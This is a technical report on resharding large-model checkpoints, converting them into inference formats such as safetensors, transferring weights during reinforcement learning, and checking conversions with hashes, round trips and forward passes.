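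| Model | Hardware | Save | Convert | Load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4 machines with NVIDIA A100 GPUs | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 1.38 |
| 13 billion | 8 with A100 | 0.38 | 1.17 | 0.47 | 2.02 |
| 42 billion, mixture of experts | 8 with A100 | 0.42 | 2.64 | 0.58 | 3.64 |
| 176 billion | 48 with A100 | 0.48 | 1.67 | 0.68 | 2.83 |
| 1 trillion | 128 with AMD MI250X | 0.50 | 2.93 | 0.69 | 4.12 |

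The times grow slowly because the larger models also had more machines to share the work. The paper gives the AMD cluster's storage bandwidth as 3 GB per second, which must be the figure for each machine, because saving 12 TB in half a minute takes 400 GB per second, about what 128 such machines can write together. A company that reshards the same model on a few machines would wait much longer. The paper reports that parallel conversion was 14 to 257 times as fast as converting one piece at a time, as many improvised scripts do. That is a weak baseline, and the comparison does not include load-time resharding.

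On July 4, 2022, almost three months into training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the project's allocation of 48 machines expired and the replacement cluster had only 24. According to Lian and colleagues, Universal Checkpointing allowed the run to continue on the smaller cluster.

Wan and colleagues compared ByteCheckpoint with the other two load-time systems. The table gives the time to load the weights and optimizer state into a new layout.

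| Model | Change in GPUs | Baseline | ByteCheckpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, 4 billion parameters | 32 to 64 | DCP, 75 s | 16 s |
| Video model, 4 billion parameters | 128 to 64 | DCP, 91 s | 14 s |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 2,400 to 4,800 | Megatron Core, 126 s | 62 s |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 4,800 to 2,400 | Megatron Core, 65 s | 54 s |

The small video model accounts for much of the average speedup of 3.6 times. For the language model, ByteCheckpoint was only 2.0 and 1.2 times as fast. Neither baseline supported ByteDance's storage system, so Wan and colleagues added that support. When they included each job's position in its training data, the two language-model times rose to 401 and 116 seconds, because only a few workers hold the record of that position and the rest have to wait for them.

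The models resharded in these tests were much smaller than the largest models. In production, ByteCheckpoint loaded a 405-billion-parameter model onto 8,960 GPUs in 129 seconds, but without resharding it. The two papers used different hardware and models, so their times don't show which system is faster. They do show that an automated program can finish in minutes what used to take ByteDance's scripts up to half an hour. Both groups checked their results mainly by comparing the training loss before and after resharding.

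### How often one company reshards

The cases that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance in six months divide as follows:

| Reason | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 | 5% |
| Moving between training stages | 13,080 | 38% |
| Running an evaluation | 19,844 | 57% |
| Total | 34,794 | 100% |

That comes to about 190 cases a day. The counts cover all the text, image and video models on a platform with tens of thousands of GPUs, so they don't show how often a team reshards one frontier model. Many of the models were probably small. Jobs that ran on Megatron's training software used an average of 301 GPUs, but those on the next two most common frameworks averaged only 25 and 6.

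More than half of the cases in the breakdown were evaluations, which required the weights but not the optimizer state because they only run the model. Lost machines and changed clusters, which papers on resharding usually list first as reasons for it, accounted for one case in twenty.

### What current tools cannot do

Megatron Core saves optimizer state in one of two formats. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *dist_checkpointing package*, the default format saves and loads quickly but does not allow changes in model parallelism, including the number of tensor-parallel and pipeline groups. The other format is slower but allows any such change. NVIDIA recommends training with the fast format and switching to the slow one when a run resumes under a new layout. The instructions do not explain how the last fast-format checkpoint then loads, so teams would do well to test the switch before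 they need it.

Software updates can also prevent parts of old checkpoints from loading directly. NVIDIA removed one of the fields that describe optimizer shards, so current versions of its software cannot directly load optimizer states saved with version 0.14 or earlier. The weights still load. The suggested fix for the optimizer states is to run one step of a dummy training job with version 0.15, which loads the old checkpoint and saves it in the new format. A company with a list of approved programs would have to keep version 0.15 on it or convert its archive before that version becomes unavailable.

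KempnerForge, a training program from Harvard's Kempner Institute, uses DCP and can load a checkpoint on more or fewer GPUs without a separate conversion. It can't change the number of pipeline stages this way, because it saves each stage in its own folder. *Resharding*, a page of the program's documentation, tells users to merge the stages into a single Hugging Face state dict, a table that maps tensor names to tensors, and then convert that back into a DCP checkpoint. This writes two more copies of the weights to disk. The page does not mention the optimizer state, which a Hugging Face file normally leaves out, so a run converted this way may have to restart without Adam's averages.

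The same page lists several ways a load can go wrong without stopping. If the new model contains a tensor that the checkpoint lacks, DCP prints a warning and leaves the tensor at its initial values. If the checkpoint contains a tensor that the new model lacks, DCP skips it without any message. Even after a perfect load, going from 16 to 64 GPUs changes the training run by making each batch four times as large, unless someone adjusts the settings. DCP will also convert bfloat16 weights to float32 while loading, so a job that seems only to rearrange the weights can also change their data type.

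DeepSpeed's converter has a similar gap. If some of the experts' optimizer files are missing, it writes the weights anyway and skips the averages it cannot find. Its guide covers changes in the number of expert groups and data-parallel groups, but not changes that involve expert and tensor parallelism together.

Published comparisons of these tools go out of date quickly. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, DCP could not change the degree of model parallelism, and Megatron Core's checkpoints failed with a mixture-of-experts model and with a switch to ZeRO. These failures produced error messages, so they were easy to notice. The Kempner Institute now lists changes in both tensor and expert parallelism as working with DCP. Anyone approving a fixed resharding program therefore has to approve a specific version and test it on the exact layout change the company needs.

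### Resharding after every training step

Reinforcement learning repeats this work throughout a run. After every update, the GPUs that train the model have to send the new weights to the inference engines, which generate answers and use their own layout. *When Shards Fly* (2026) distinguishes these transfers from checkpoint resharding because both sides are live programs and the weights go directly from one memory to the other. Both processes match shards in much the same way.

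The two layouts can differ a great deal. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with Kimi K2, whose weights take up 2.05 TB. The trainer used eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages on 32 machines with eight GPUs each. Another 32 machines formed eight inference engines, each holding a complete copy of the model with its experts spread over 32 GPUs. Over a thousand updates, such a run would deliver 8,000 complete copies of the weights without writing one to disk. The paper also reports that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27 percent of the total time idle, waiting for weights.

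Preparing and loading the weights can take much longer than sending them over the network. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB of weights to six engines after every step. The network could carry the weights to a machine in 0.7 seconds, but an update took 15 to 18 seconds. The rest of the time was spent gathering the shards, changing names and shapes, and loading the result. The trainer processes one layer at a time to save memory, and stacks each layer's 512 experts in the order the engines require. It never sends one 95 GiB table, because each engine keeps its own copy.

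Since the layouts stay fixed during a run, a program can plan the transfer once. In *fabric-lib* (2025), a controller collects the names and memory locations of all tensors before training begins. It then computes a table listing which data each training GPU must send to which address, and the GPUs reuse the table after every step.

Errors in that table are dangerous because the program repeats them at every update. Jiang and colleagues criticize Awex, a system from Ant Group, for relying on handwritten rules for each model and each pair of programs. If an update to an inference engine changes how the engine loads a model, the old rules produce a wrong result without an error message.

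WeightBridge derives the table by experiment. Every inference engine already has a function that loads a checkpoint into the engine's own layout. WeightBridge gives this function a dummy checkpoint in which each number is its own position (0, 1, 2 and so on). If the number 17 appears at some place in a GPU's memory, the real weight from position 17 belongs there. WeightBridge does the same with the trainer's loading function, then compares the two results to find which weights each GPU has to send. This step uses no real weights, so engineers could in principle develop and check it on machines outside the protected setup. The method works only if the loading functions move numbers without altering them. All the tests used bfloat16 for both the trainer and the inference engine, and Jiang and colleagues leave transfers between different number formats to later work.

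WeightBridge also plans the route so that the trainer sends out just one copy of the model in total. If four inference GPUs on two machines each need all the weights, every GPU first receives a different quarter. The machines then exchange quarters until each has a full set, and the GPUs within a machine share them over its faster internal links. The time for an update can't fall below

$$T_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{M}{B_T},\;\frac{M_v}{B_v}\right),$$

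where $M$ is the size of the model, $B_T$ the total rate at which the trainer can send, $M_v$ the amount that inference machine $v$ needs and $B_v$ the rate at which it can receive. The slowest inference machine sets the second term.

For Kimi K2, each inference machine needs about a quarter of the model, or 510 GB, and can receive 400 GB per second, so the transfer takes at least about 1.3 seconds. With WeightBridge, the average GPU sat idle for about twice that long. The two methods built into Miles, the open-source framework that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, took 5.4 and 16.6 times as long as WeightBridge, or roughly 14 and 43 seconds. The paper's headline figure, a 42-fold reduction, comes from its smallest model, which has 16 billion parameters and ran on two machines.

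Some of these systems save time by making extra copies of the weights in main memory. WeightBridge has an optional mode that stores the new weights in the main memory of the training machines, so training can continue during the transfer. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training machine puts the full model weights into a buffer in its main memory, and inference machines fetch the latest version whenever they join. The system is meant for cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, so the set of computers holding the complete weights keeps changing during the run. Under the rules for a weight enclave, each of those machines would have to be inside the enclave before it fetched the weights.

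## How does a training checkpoint become an inference file?

Resharding usually keeps a tensor's name and data type, but format conversion often changes both. Some conversion mistakes cause an error when the file is loaded, while others let it load normally but make the model's answers worse than the original's.

Many training programs stack related matrices because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. The table compares such a stacked layout with the tensors in the published files for one layer of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral. The layer has eight experts, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers. Its attention uses 32 query heads but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, and each head handles 128 numbers.

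| Part of the layer | Stacked for training | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| Attention inputs | One matrix, 6,144 × 4,096 | `q_proj`, 4,096 × 4,096; `k_proj` and `v_proj`, 1,024 × 4,096 each |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | `o_proj`, same shape |
| Router | 8 × 4,096 | `gate`, same shape |
| Each expert's inputs | One matrix, 28,672 × 4,096 | `w1` and `w3`, 14,336 × 4,096 each |
| Each expert's output | 4,096 × 14,336 | `w2`, same shape |
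| Normalization | Two lists of 4,096 | Same |

### Dropping the optimizer state and renaming tensors

The layer has about 1.45 billion weights. It takes up 20.3 GB in the training checkpoint, at 14 bytes per weight, and the converter keeps only the weights themselves, which take up 2.9 GB in bfloat16. Nobody can rebuild the optimizer state from the inference file, so a team that may want to resume training has to keep the original checkpoint. A file that still contains the optimizer state by accident is easy to notice because it is seven times too large. It is harder to notice that the converter has saved one of Adam's two averages in place of a weight, because the averages have the same shapes as the weights and the file would pass every check of names and shapes.

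After merging the shards, as in resharding, the converter renames the tensors. A program can undo the renaming if old and new names correspond one to one. A misspelled name leaves the loader with one missing tensor and one unexpected tensor. According to Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading*, a guide to its Transformers library, the loader initializes missing tensors and lists the problem in a report. The load can therefore finish with an untrained matrix, as it can with DCP.

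If the converter swaps the names of two tensors that have the same shape, such as `k_proj` and `v_proj`, no error or warning appears. Mistakes in layer numbers can also go unreported. If each pipeline stage counts its layers from 0, the converter has to add the number of layers in the earlier stages, and a wrong sum puts a layer in the wrong place.

### Splitting, transposing and reordering matrices

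To split the attention matrix correctly, the converter needs the order of its rows as well as the sizes of its parts. NVIDIA's Megatron software stores the heads in groups. For Mixtral, each group has four query heads, one key head and one value head, which take up 768 rows, and eight groups make up the matrix's 6,144 rows. The converter has to collect the first 512 rows of every group for `q_proj`, the next 128 for `k_proj` and the last 128 for `v_proj`. If it treated the matrix as if all the queries came first, it would use the top 4,096 rows as `q_proj`. The result would have the right shape, but 1,280 of its rows would belong to keys or values, and only the first 512 would be in the right place. Given the number of heads and the row order, a program can reverse the correct split exactly.

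The Hugging Face guide splits such a matrix with `Chunk`, which cuts a tensor into equal parts. This works for models with the same number of query, key and value heads. For Mixtral, it would give three pieces of 2,048 rows, none of which is the right size. That mistake is easy to catch because loaders normally compare shapes. DCP, for example, stops and reports both the expected and the saved shape, according to the Kempner Institute.

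Each expert's input matrix splits into `w1` and `w3`, which have the same shape but different jobs. For an input $x$, the expert computes

$$\mathrm{silu}(w_1x)\cdot(w_3x),\qquad \mathrm{silu}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two products are 2 and −1, the result is −1.76. With the matrices exchanged, it is −0.54.

Some programs store a matrix with one row per output and others with one row per input, so the converter may have to transpose it, which is reversible. The safetensors source code on docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, includes a test with the tensor shapes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2's attention input matrix is 768 × 2,304, so a loader would detect a forgotten transpose from the shape. The attention output matrix is 768 × 768, and transposing it doesn't change its shape, so the same check would miss the error. This also applies to `q_proj` and `o_proj` in the Mixtral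 layer, which are square.

Models with rotary position embeddings may need another change. These embeddings make attention depend on the distance between tokens. The program divides each query and key head into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. In a head with eight numbers, some programs pair neighbors (0 with 1, 2 with 3), while others pair the two halves (0 with 4, 1 with 5). To get from the first convention to the second, the converter reorders the rows of `q_proj` and `k_proj` within each head:

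$$0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7\;\longrightarrow\;0,2,4,6,1,3,5,7.$$

The reordering loses no information, but a program has to use the right permutation to undo it. Hugging Face's guide lists the operation as its own reverse, which is true for a head with four numbers. With eight, applying it twice gives 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7 instead of the original order, and with Mixtral's 128, it takes seven applications to restore that order. Unless the software uses a different permutation when it saves, a model that is converted and then converted back will come out scrambled.

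Skipping the reordering doesn't change any shape either, but it does change the attention scores. Suppose a head has four numbers, and the first pair turns by 1 radian per position and the second by 0.01. If a query and a key both equal (1, 1, 0, 0) and are $n$ tokens apart, their attention score should be $2\cos n$. A program that pairs the wrong numbers computes $\cos n+\cos 0.01n$ instead.

| Distance | Correct score | Score with the wrong pairs |
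|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −1.98 | 0.01 |

The error disappears at distance zero, so a quick test with a one-token prompt would miss it. In ordinary attention, a single token receives all the weight whatever its score, so the test would pass even if every query and key were wrong.

### Vocabulary padding, tied embeddings and experts

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Training software often pads the embedding matrix to a convenient size, such as the next multiple of 128, which is 50,304. The converter removes the 47 filler rows, and anyone who needs them later can add new ones. If the converter leaves them in, a loader that requires 50,257 rows fails. If it also writes 50,304 into the model's configuration file, the load succeeds, but the model may occasionally output a token ID that has no text. If the converter removes the first 47 rows instead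 of the last 47, the matrix has the right number of rows but every token gets the wrong vector.

GPT-2 also reuses its embedding matrix as the output matrix, so its tensor list in the safetensors test has no separate output matrix. Dropping the second copy is reversible because the two are identical. But if a model's configuration file wrongly marks the two matrices as shared when they differ, the loader can use the embedding matrix for both and ignore the real output matrix.

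Mixtral's published files store each expert separately, but Transformers stacks the eight `w1` matrices into one tensor, does the same with `w3`, and joins the two stacks. It can reverse this by splitting the tensor. The experts must stay in order because each row of the router corresponds to one expert. A program that sorts names as text would put expert 10 before expert 2. This doesn't affect Mixtral, which has eight experts, but in a model with more than ten, tokens would go to the wrong experts. The load would still succeed because all the experts have the same shape.

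Stacking also takes memory, because a converter briefly holds some weights twice even if it writes only one file. Hugging Face puts the theoretical peak at the size of the whole model plus the tensors needed for the largest stacking or joining operation. For one Mixtral layer, `w1` and `w3` together take up 1.9 GB in bfloat16.

### Casting to the target precision

The main mistakes in casting are choosing the wrong format and rounding at the wrong moment, and no program can undo them. For example, a bfloat16 weight of about 70,000 is too large for float16 and becomes infinite.

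Rounding in two stages can give a different result from rounding once. For example, a weight of 1.063 might be converted to the 8-bit format E4M3, ignoring scale factors. The nearest E4M3 numbers are 1 and 1.125, and 1.063 is just above their midpoint of 1.0625, so it should round to 1.125. But if an earlier step cast the weight to bfloat16, it became exactly 1.0625, which the usual rule for ties rounds down to 1. Both conversions produce files that load, and neither has a rounding bug. A reproducible conversion therefore has to specify whether it starts from the 32-bit master copy or the 16-bit weights.

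### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies that a safetensors file starts with eight bytes giving the length of the header, followed by the header in JSON (a common text format for structured data) and then the raw numbers. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and the positions where its data begins and ends, counted from the start of the data section.

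The matrix $W$ from the first section, with the numbers 1 to 8 in two rows, needs this header if it is stored in bfloat16 under the name `w`:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2,4],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

The header has 58 characters, and the standard writer adds spaces to reach a multiple of eight. The complete file is 88 bytes long:

| Bytes | Content (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
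| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length, 64 |
| 8–65 | `7B 22 77 22 … 7D 7D` | The header text |
| 66–71 | `20 20 20 20 20 20` | Six spaces |
| 72–79 | `80 3F 00 40 40 40 80 40` | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 80–87 | `A0 40 C0 40 E0 40 00 41` | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The file stores each bfloat16 number in two bytes, with the less significant byte first. Bfloat16 represents 1 as hexadecimal 3F80, so the file stores it as `80 3F`.

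The reading code on docs.rs rejects a header longer than 100 million bytes. The tensors must follow one another without gaps or overlaps, the last must end where the file ends, and each tensor's length must match its shape and number type. If the example header gave the shape as `[2,5]`, the code would reject the file because that shape needs 20 bytes and the tensor has 16. The shape `[4,2]` would pass, as would the label `F16` in place of `BF16`, because neither changes the length. With the `F16` label, the same bytes would be read as 1.875, 2, 2.125, 2.25 and so on up to 2.5.

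The layout lets a program read the header first and then only the slices it needs. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds. An engineer can also check all the names and shapes without seeing any weights. But a header can also contain free-form text, up to the 100 MB limit. At RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour, 100 MB is 250 hours of output, so a company that lets engineers export headers would have to restrict what goes into them.

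### Why safetensors replaced pickle

PyTorch's save and load functions use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, by default, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to arbitrary functions, so loading the file can run code hidden in it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a model on Hugging Face's site, called goober2, that tried to open a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. The article suggests that security researchers made it. On a machine that holds a company's weights, such code would have the same access to them as the program that loaded the file.

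PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, which accepts tensors and simple data and blocks arbitrary function calls. It became the default in version 2.6, released in 2025. The safetensors format goes further and stores no instructions. But saving to safetensors doesn't make a conversion safe if the converter first opens an untrusted pickle file.

*EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) found that the Safetensors project's own conversion script loaded PyTorch files without the restricted mode, so a malicious model could take over the machine converting it. The developers responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt.

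### What the audit found

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* is more favorable than the auditors' verdict. Dahlgren and colleagues at Trail of Bits, a security company, spent two person-weeks on the library in March 2023. They made ten findings, none of high severity, and Hugging Face had resolved nine by late April. But the auditors also reported significant flaws, and rated the library weak in arithmetic, data handling and documentation, though strong in memory safety and error handling.

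The most notable flaw allowed a file to contain extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second model in another format, and two programs could load different models from the same file. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors published their report as a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive. The file reader now rejects files with extra data.

Another finding was that the standard reader rejects headers that use a tensor name twice, but other JSON readers keep either the first entry or the last. A company that inspects a file with one reader and serves it with another could therefore approve one model and run a different one. The specification now forbids duplicate names but warns that some readers may not enforce the rule.

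Dahlgren and colleagues counted this finding as resolved because Hugging Face had improved the documentation. They did the same with the finding about infinite and undefined values, which the format still allows. The auditors also recommended adding a version number, putting an identifying mark at the start of each file and eventually replacing JSON. The current code still reads the header length first and still uses JSON. The audit did not examine whether converters preserve a model, and the library has changed considerably since.

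### Adoption and governance

The format spread mainly through open models. On April 8, 2026, it joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default for distributing models on the company's site and elsewhere, and says tens of thousands of models use it. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes a foundation executive calling it a de facto standard for open-weight models. Both organizations have an interest in the project's success, and neither announcement covers what companies use for models they keep secret.

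The Linux Foundation now holds the safetensors trademark and code repository. Hugging Face's two main maintainers still run the project day to day and sit on its steering committee. PyTorch had already listed safetensors support in DCP as a feature of version 2.8, released in 2025. Planned additions include loading functions for tensor and pipeline parallelism, and Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team to use the format in PyTorch itself. If that succeeds, training checkpoints and inference files could share a file format, but a converter would still have to change tensor names and shapes.

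### How much code a new architecture needs

In version 5 of Transformers, a conversion is a list of rules for a model family. One kind of rule replaces part of a tensor's name. The other collects all tensors whose names match a pattern and applies operations such as splitting, joining, stacking or transposing. The GitHub pull request that introduced the system moved conversion out of the general loading code and into explicit entries for each family.

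The amount of new code depends on the model. According to Hugging Face, most models without experts, such as Llama, need no mapping because the file already matches the program. Mixtral needs one renaming rule and two conversion rules. DeepSeek-V3 needs a single line to reuse the mapping for Qwen2's mixture-of-experts model. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 VL needed a new function because it keeps its text and image experts in one list, and none of the standard operations could separate them.

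Short rules are easier for a reviewer to check than a long script, but the documentation is not a reliable guide to what the rules do, so a reviewer would have to read the code and run it. The Hugging Face guide says in one place that the loader divides tensors among processors before converting them, and in another that it does so afterwards. It also gives the joined Mixtral tensor the shape 8 × 4,096 × 28,672, but joining the shapes in its example along the dimension named in its code would give 8 × 8,192 × 14,336. The published matrices are 14,336 × 4,096, so the actual result should be 8 × 28,672 × 4,096.

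NVIDIA's *conversion mapping* describes a function in NeMo AutoModel, a training library, that returns the same rules from Transformers. Reusing the rules saves work, but a wrong rule would affect both libraries, so comparing their results would not reveal it. Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's converter between Megatron and Hugging Face checkpoints, and vLLM, a widely used inference program, have their own code for each model family. Developers also have to adapt the converter in MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework, to new models. MindSpore's *Weight Conversion Development Adaptation* starts with the function that translates tensor names.

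A mapping can also depend on the version of the library it is used with. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, a note from ByteDance's training framework VeOmni, lists Transformers 5.9.0 as the only supported version. Another release of the note lists 5.2.0 instead. An approval therefore has to specify the library version, as with resharding programs.

### Three documented bugs

The release notes for safetensors 0.8.0, reproduced in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), describe a bug in which the library silently ignored the step size when reading slices. A program requesting every eighth column of a matrix could receive all of them. PyTorch users were unaffected because PyTorch did the slicing itself. The bug matters for conversion because reordering rows for rotary embeddings means taking every second row. A converter that relied on the library for this would get twice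 as many rows as requested, which a shape check should catch.

In the same release, the library began saving to a temporary file first and renaming it at the end. Safetensors can leave a tensor on disk until a program needs it, so a program that saved a new file under the same name could overwrite data it still had to read. GitHub lists the fix only by its title, which does not mention any damaged models. It is still safest for a converter to write to a new location and leave the original alone.

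A third bug came from an attempt to make the format stricter. Dahlgren and colleagues had recommended rejecting tensors that contain no numbers, and Hugging Face added the check. But PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors in legitimate models, which the new version would have refused to load. Hugging Face removed the check, and this is the only one of the ten findings that remains unresolved.

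## How can one prove that a rewrite preserved the weights?

Many conversion errors leave a file that loads normally, so a successful load proves little. A common next test is to resume training and compare the loss. Lian and colleagues resumed a 350-million-parameter model under ten other layouts. They report losses within 0.02 of the original run and attribute the differences to the varying order of additions on GPUs, but their table shows gaps of 0.01 to 0.04 in the first step after loading and up to 0.08 later. Such figures can't show whether a few rows went to the wrong place. Wan and colleagues got exactly equal losses for a 175-billion-parameter model, but only when the run resumed under the same layout.

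Because resharding and renaming only move numbers, a program can instead check every one of them for an exact match.

### Hashing tensors in a fixed order

A company can compare the old and new checkpoints bit by bit, but this requires having both at once. Hashing removes that requirement. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 32-byte value, called a hash. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. The company can therefore hash a tensor before the rewrite, hash it again afterwards and compare the two hashes.

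A toy hash shows why this works better than comparing totals. The entries of the matrix $W$ from the first section, read row by row, form the number 12345678, and the hash is the remainder when that number is divided by 97. The norm in the table, another common summary of a tensor, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Matrix | Read row by row | Sum | Norm | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
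| Original | 12345678 | 36 | 14.28 | 3 |
| Rows swapped | 56781234 | 36 | 14.28 | 53 |
| Column shards appended | 12563478 | 36 | 14.28 | 38 |

The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so about one wrong matrix in 97 would pass by luck. SHA-256 has about $10^{77}$.

Both sides have to hash the same bytes in the same order, called the canonical order. For example, a checker could translate all names into one scheme, remove padding and read each full tensor row by row. It should also hash each tensor's name, shape and number type, because otherwise a 2 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 2 matrix with the same bytes would have the same hash. It should hash the stored bits instead of the numerical values, since zero and negative zero are equal but have different bits.

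PULSESync, a system in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), follows this approach during reinforcement learning. It hashes the raw bfloat16 bits in a fixed order, so different hardware produces the same hash. For a model with seven billion parameters, the trainer usually sends a 108 MB file of changes instead of the full 14 GB. Each file comes with a hash of the complete weights that should result. If a receiving machine gets a different hash after applying the changes, it downloads the last full checkpoint again.

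### When no machine holds the whole tensor

SHA-256 processes its input in order, which is awkward when a tensor's rows are scattered over many processors. Each processor could hash its own shard, but those hashes depend on the layout. If two processors split $W$ by columns, the first processor hashes 1, 2, 5, 6, but if they split it by rows, the first processor hashes 1, 2, 3, 4 and gets a different result for the same matrix.

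The solution is to cut the full tensor into blocks whose boundaries never change, here (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). Under the column split, the first processor hashes blocks 1 and 3 and the second hashes blocks 2 and 4. Under the row split, the first takes blocks 1 and 2. Both layouts give the same four hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, which a coordinator puts in order and combines:

$$r=H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\;H(h_3,h_4)\big).$$

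This structure is a Merkle tree, and $r$ is its root. If two roots differ, a program can follow the differing branches down to the bad block, which takes about 20 steps in a tree with a million blocks. AFTUNE, an auditing system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), uses a flatter version in which accelerators hash all the blocks in parallel and a CPU then hashes the ordered list of results.

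The blocks have to be small enough that each one falls inside a single shard under every layout the company uses. Blocks of 128 by 128 numbers would work for Mixtral's attention and expert matrices with up to eight-way tensor parallelism. In bfloat16, each block takes 32 KB. A trillion-parameter model would have about 61 million blocks, and their hashes would fill 2 GB, all of which can stay inside the protected setup. ZeRO splits the optimizer state without regard to block boundaries, so processors would have to exchange parts of some blocks before hashing them.

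Some resharding steps need more than a comparison of the weights before and after. When several GPUs hold copies of a tensor, the converter of Lian and colleagues keeps the first copy and skips the others. If the copies differ, the result depends on which one came first. A checker should therefore hash all the copies beforehand and confirm that the hashes match. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running this check periodically during training. The developers introduced it to find defective GPUs, and it also exposed bugs in their own training software. When the converter instead averages copies that GPUs have updated independently, a second program must add them in the same order to reproduce the average exactly.

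Equal hashes also don't prove that someone chose the right input. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes an example from Pythia, a family of open models that researchers use to study how training progresses. One published version of the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model contained the weights of a sister model trained on deduplicated data. The files had normal sizes and loaded without trouble, and a correct conversion would have preserved the wrong weights. The researchers noticed because their procedure hashes every checkpoint and stops if two that should differ have the same hash.

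### Recomputing a cast

To verify a cast, the checker applies the rounding rule to the original weights and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the converter's output.

For float32 to bfloat16, the rule fits in one line. Bfloat16 keeps the upper 16 of the 32 bits. If $u$ is the float32 bit pattern read as a whole number, and $p$ is the last of the bits to be kept, the rounded pattern is

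$$b=\left\lfloor\frac{u+32{,}767+p}{65{,}536}\right\rfloor .$$

The division removes the lower half of the bits, and the added amount raises the upper half by one when the lower half is large enough. An exact tie goes to the pattern that ends in 0. The table gives the bits in hexadecimal.

| float32 value | Bits | If truncated | If rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | `3DCC CCCD` | `3DCC` = 0.099609375 | `3DCD` = 0.10009765625 |
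| 1.00390625 (tie) | `3F80 8000` | `3F80` = 1 | `3F80` = 1 |
| 1.01171875 (tie) | `3F81 8000` | `3F81` = 1.0078125 | `3F82` = 1.015625 |

Undefined values (NaN) need a rule of their own, because the formula can turn some of them into infinity.

Float32 has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, bit patterns, and an ordinary computer can run a converter's rounding function and a reference implementation on all of them. Engineers can therefore establish that the function is correct for every possible float32 weight before running it on real weights. They then need the protected setup only to confirm that the function ran on the right tensors and that no hardware error corrupted the result.

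Conversion to a 4-bit format with scale factors can be tested the same way if each block's scale is computed from its weights by a fixed rule, such as dividing the largest weight by a constant. Some converters instead choose the scales by running the model on sample text. The checker can then accept the scales as given and test only the rounding. If the method also adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error, the checker has to repeat the whole procedure on identical software and hardware. A converter that rounds at random has to record the random numbers or their seed.

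### What a round trip misses

In a round-trip test, a program converts a checkpoint to the new format and back, and compares the result with the original bit by bit. This catches missing tensors and lost precision. If the conversion includes a cast, the test has to start from the less precise format, because rounding is irreversible.

The test can't detect a mapping that is wrong in both directions. Suppose a converter writes the key matrix under the name `v_proj` and the value matrix under `k_proj`, and the return converter makes the same swap. The return conversion restores every bit, but the intermediate file contains a broken model. This error is likely when both directions use the same table of names, as they do in recent versions of Hugging Face's Transformers.

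A test on a small model can also miss an error that a test on a large one would catch. For example, a return converter that repeats the reordering for rotary embeddings instead of reversing it would pass on a model with four numbers per attention head but fail on Mixtral.

A better test compares the converted file with a separately written list of where each number should go. Engineers can do this with dummy weights that encode their own positions, as WeightBridge does to plan its transfers. Bfloat16 can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256, so one dummy file can't label all the positions in a large matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has $256^3$ positions, so three files are enough if each holds one base-256 digit of the position.

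### Correct numbers in the wrong program

A model can give wrong answers even when every number in its file is in place, because the program that loads the file may use the numbers differently. Some programs store a normalization weight as its difference from 1, so 0.02 means 1.02, but a program without that convention would multiply by 0.02. The configuration file may also describe 4,096 query rows as 64 heads of 64 rows each when the model has 32 heads of 128. Neither error changes the shapes or hashes of the weights.

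Only a forward pass, in which the model processes text, exposes such errors. The tester gives the original and new programs the same prompts, each longer than one token, and checks that their next-token scores match within a tolerance.

A forward pass can't replace the hashes because it uses only the embedding rows for the tokens in the prompt and, in a mixture-of-experts model, only the experts that the router selects. A damaged row for a rare token could go unnoticed through thousands of prompts, but a single hash comparison would find it.

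### Silent errors in storage and processors

A correct program can still write a wrong file if the hardware makes an unreported error, called silent data corruption. The Laguna report explains that error-correcting codes protect memory chips but not a GPU's arithmetic circuits or the registers between them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) names high temperatures, heavy workloads and the number of devices as reasons large systems are more affected by it.

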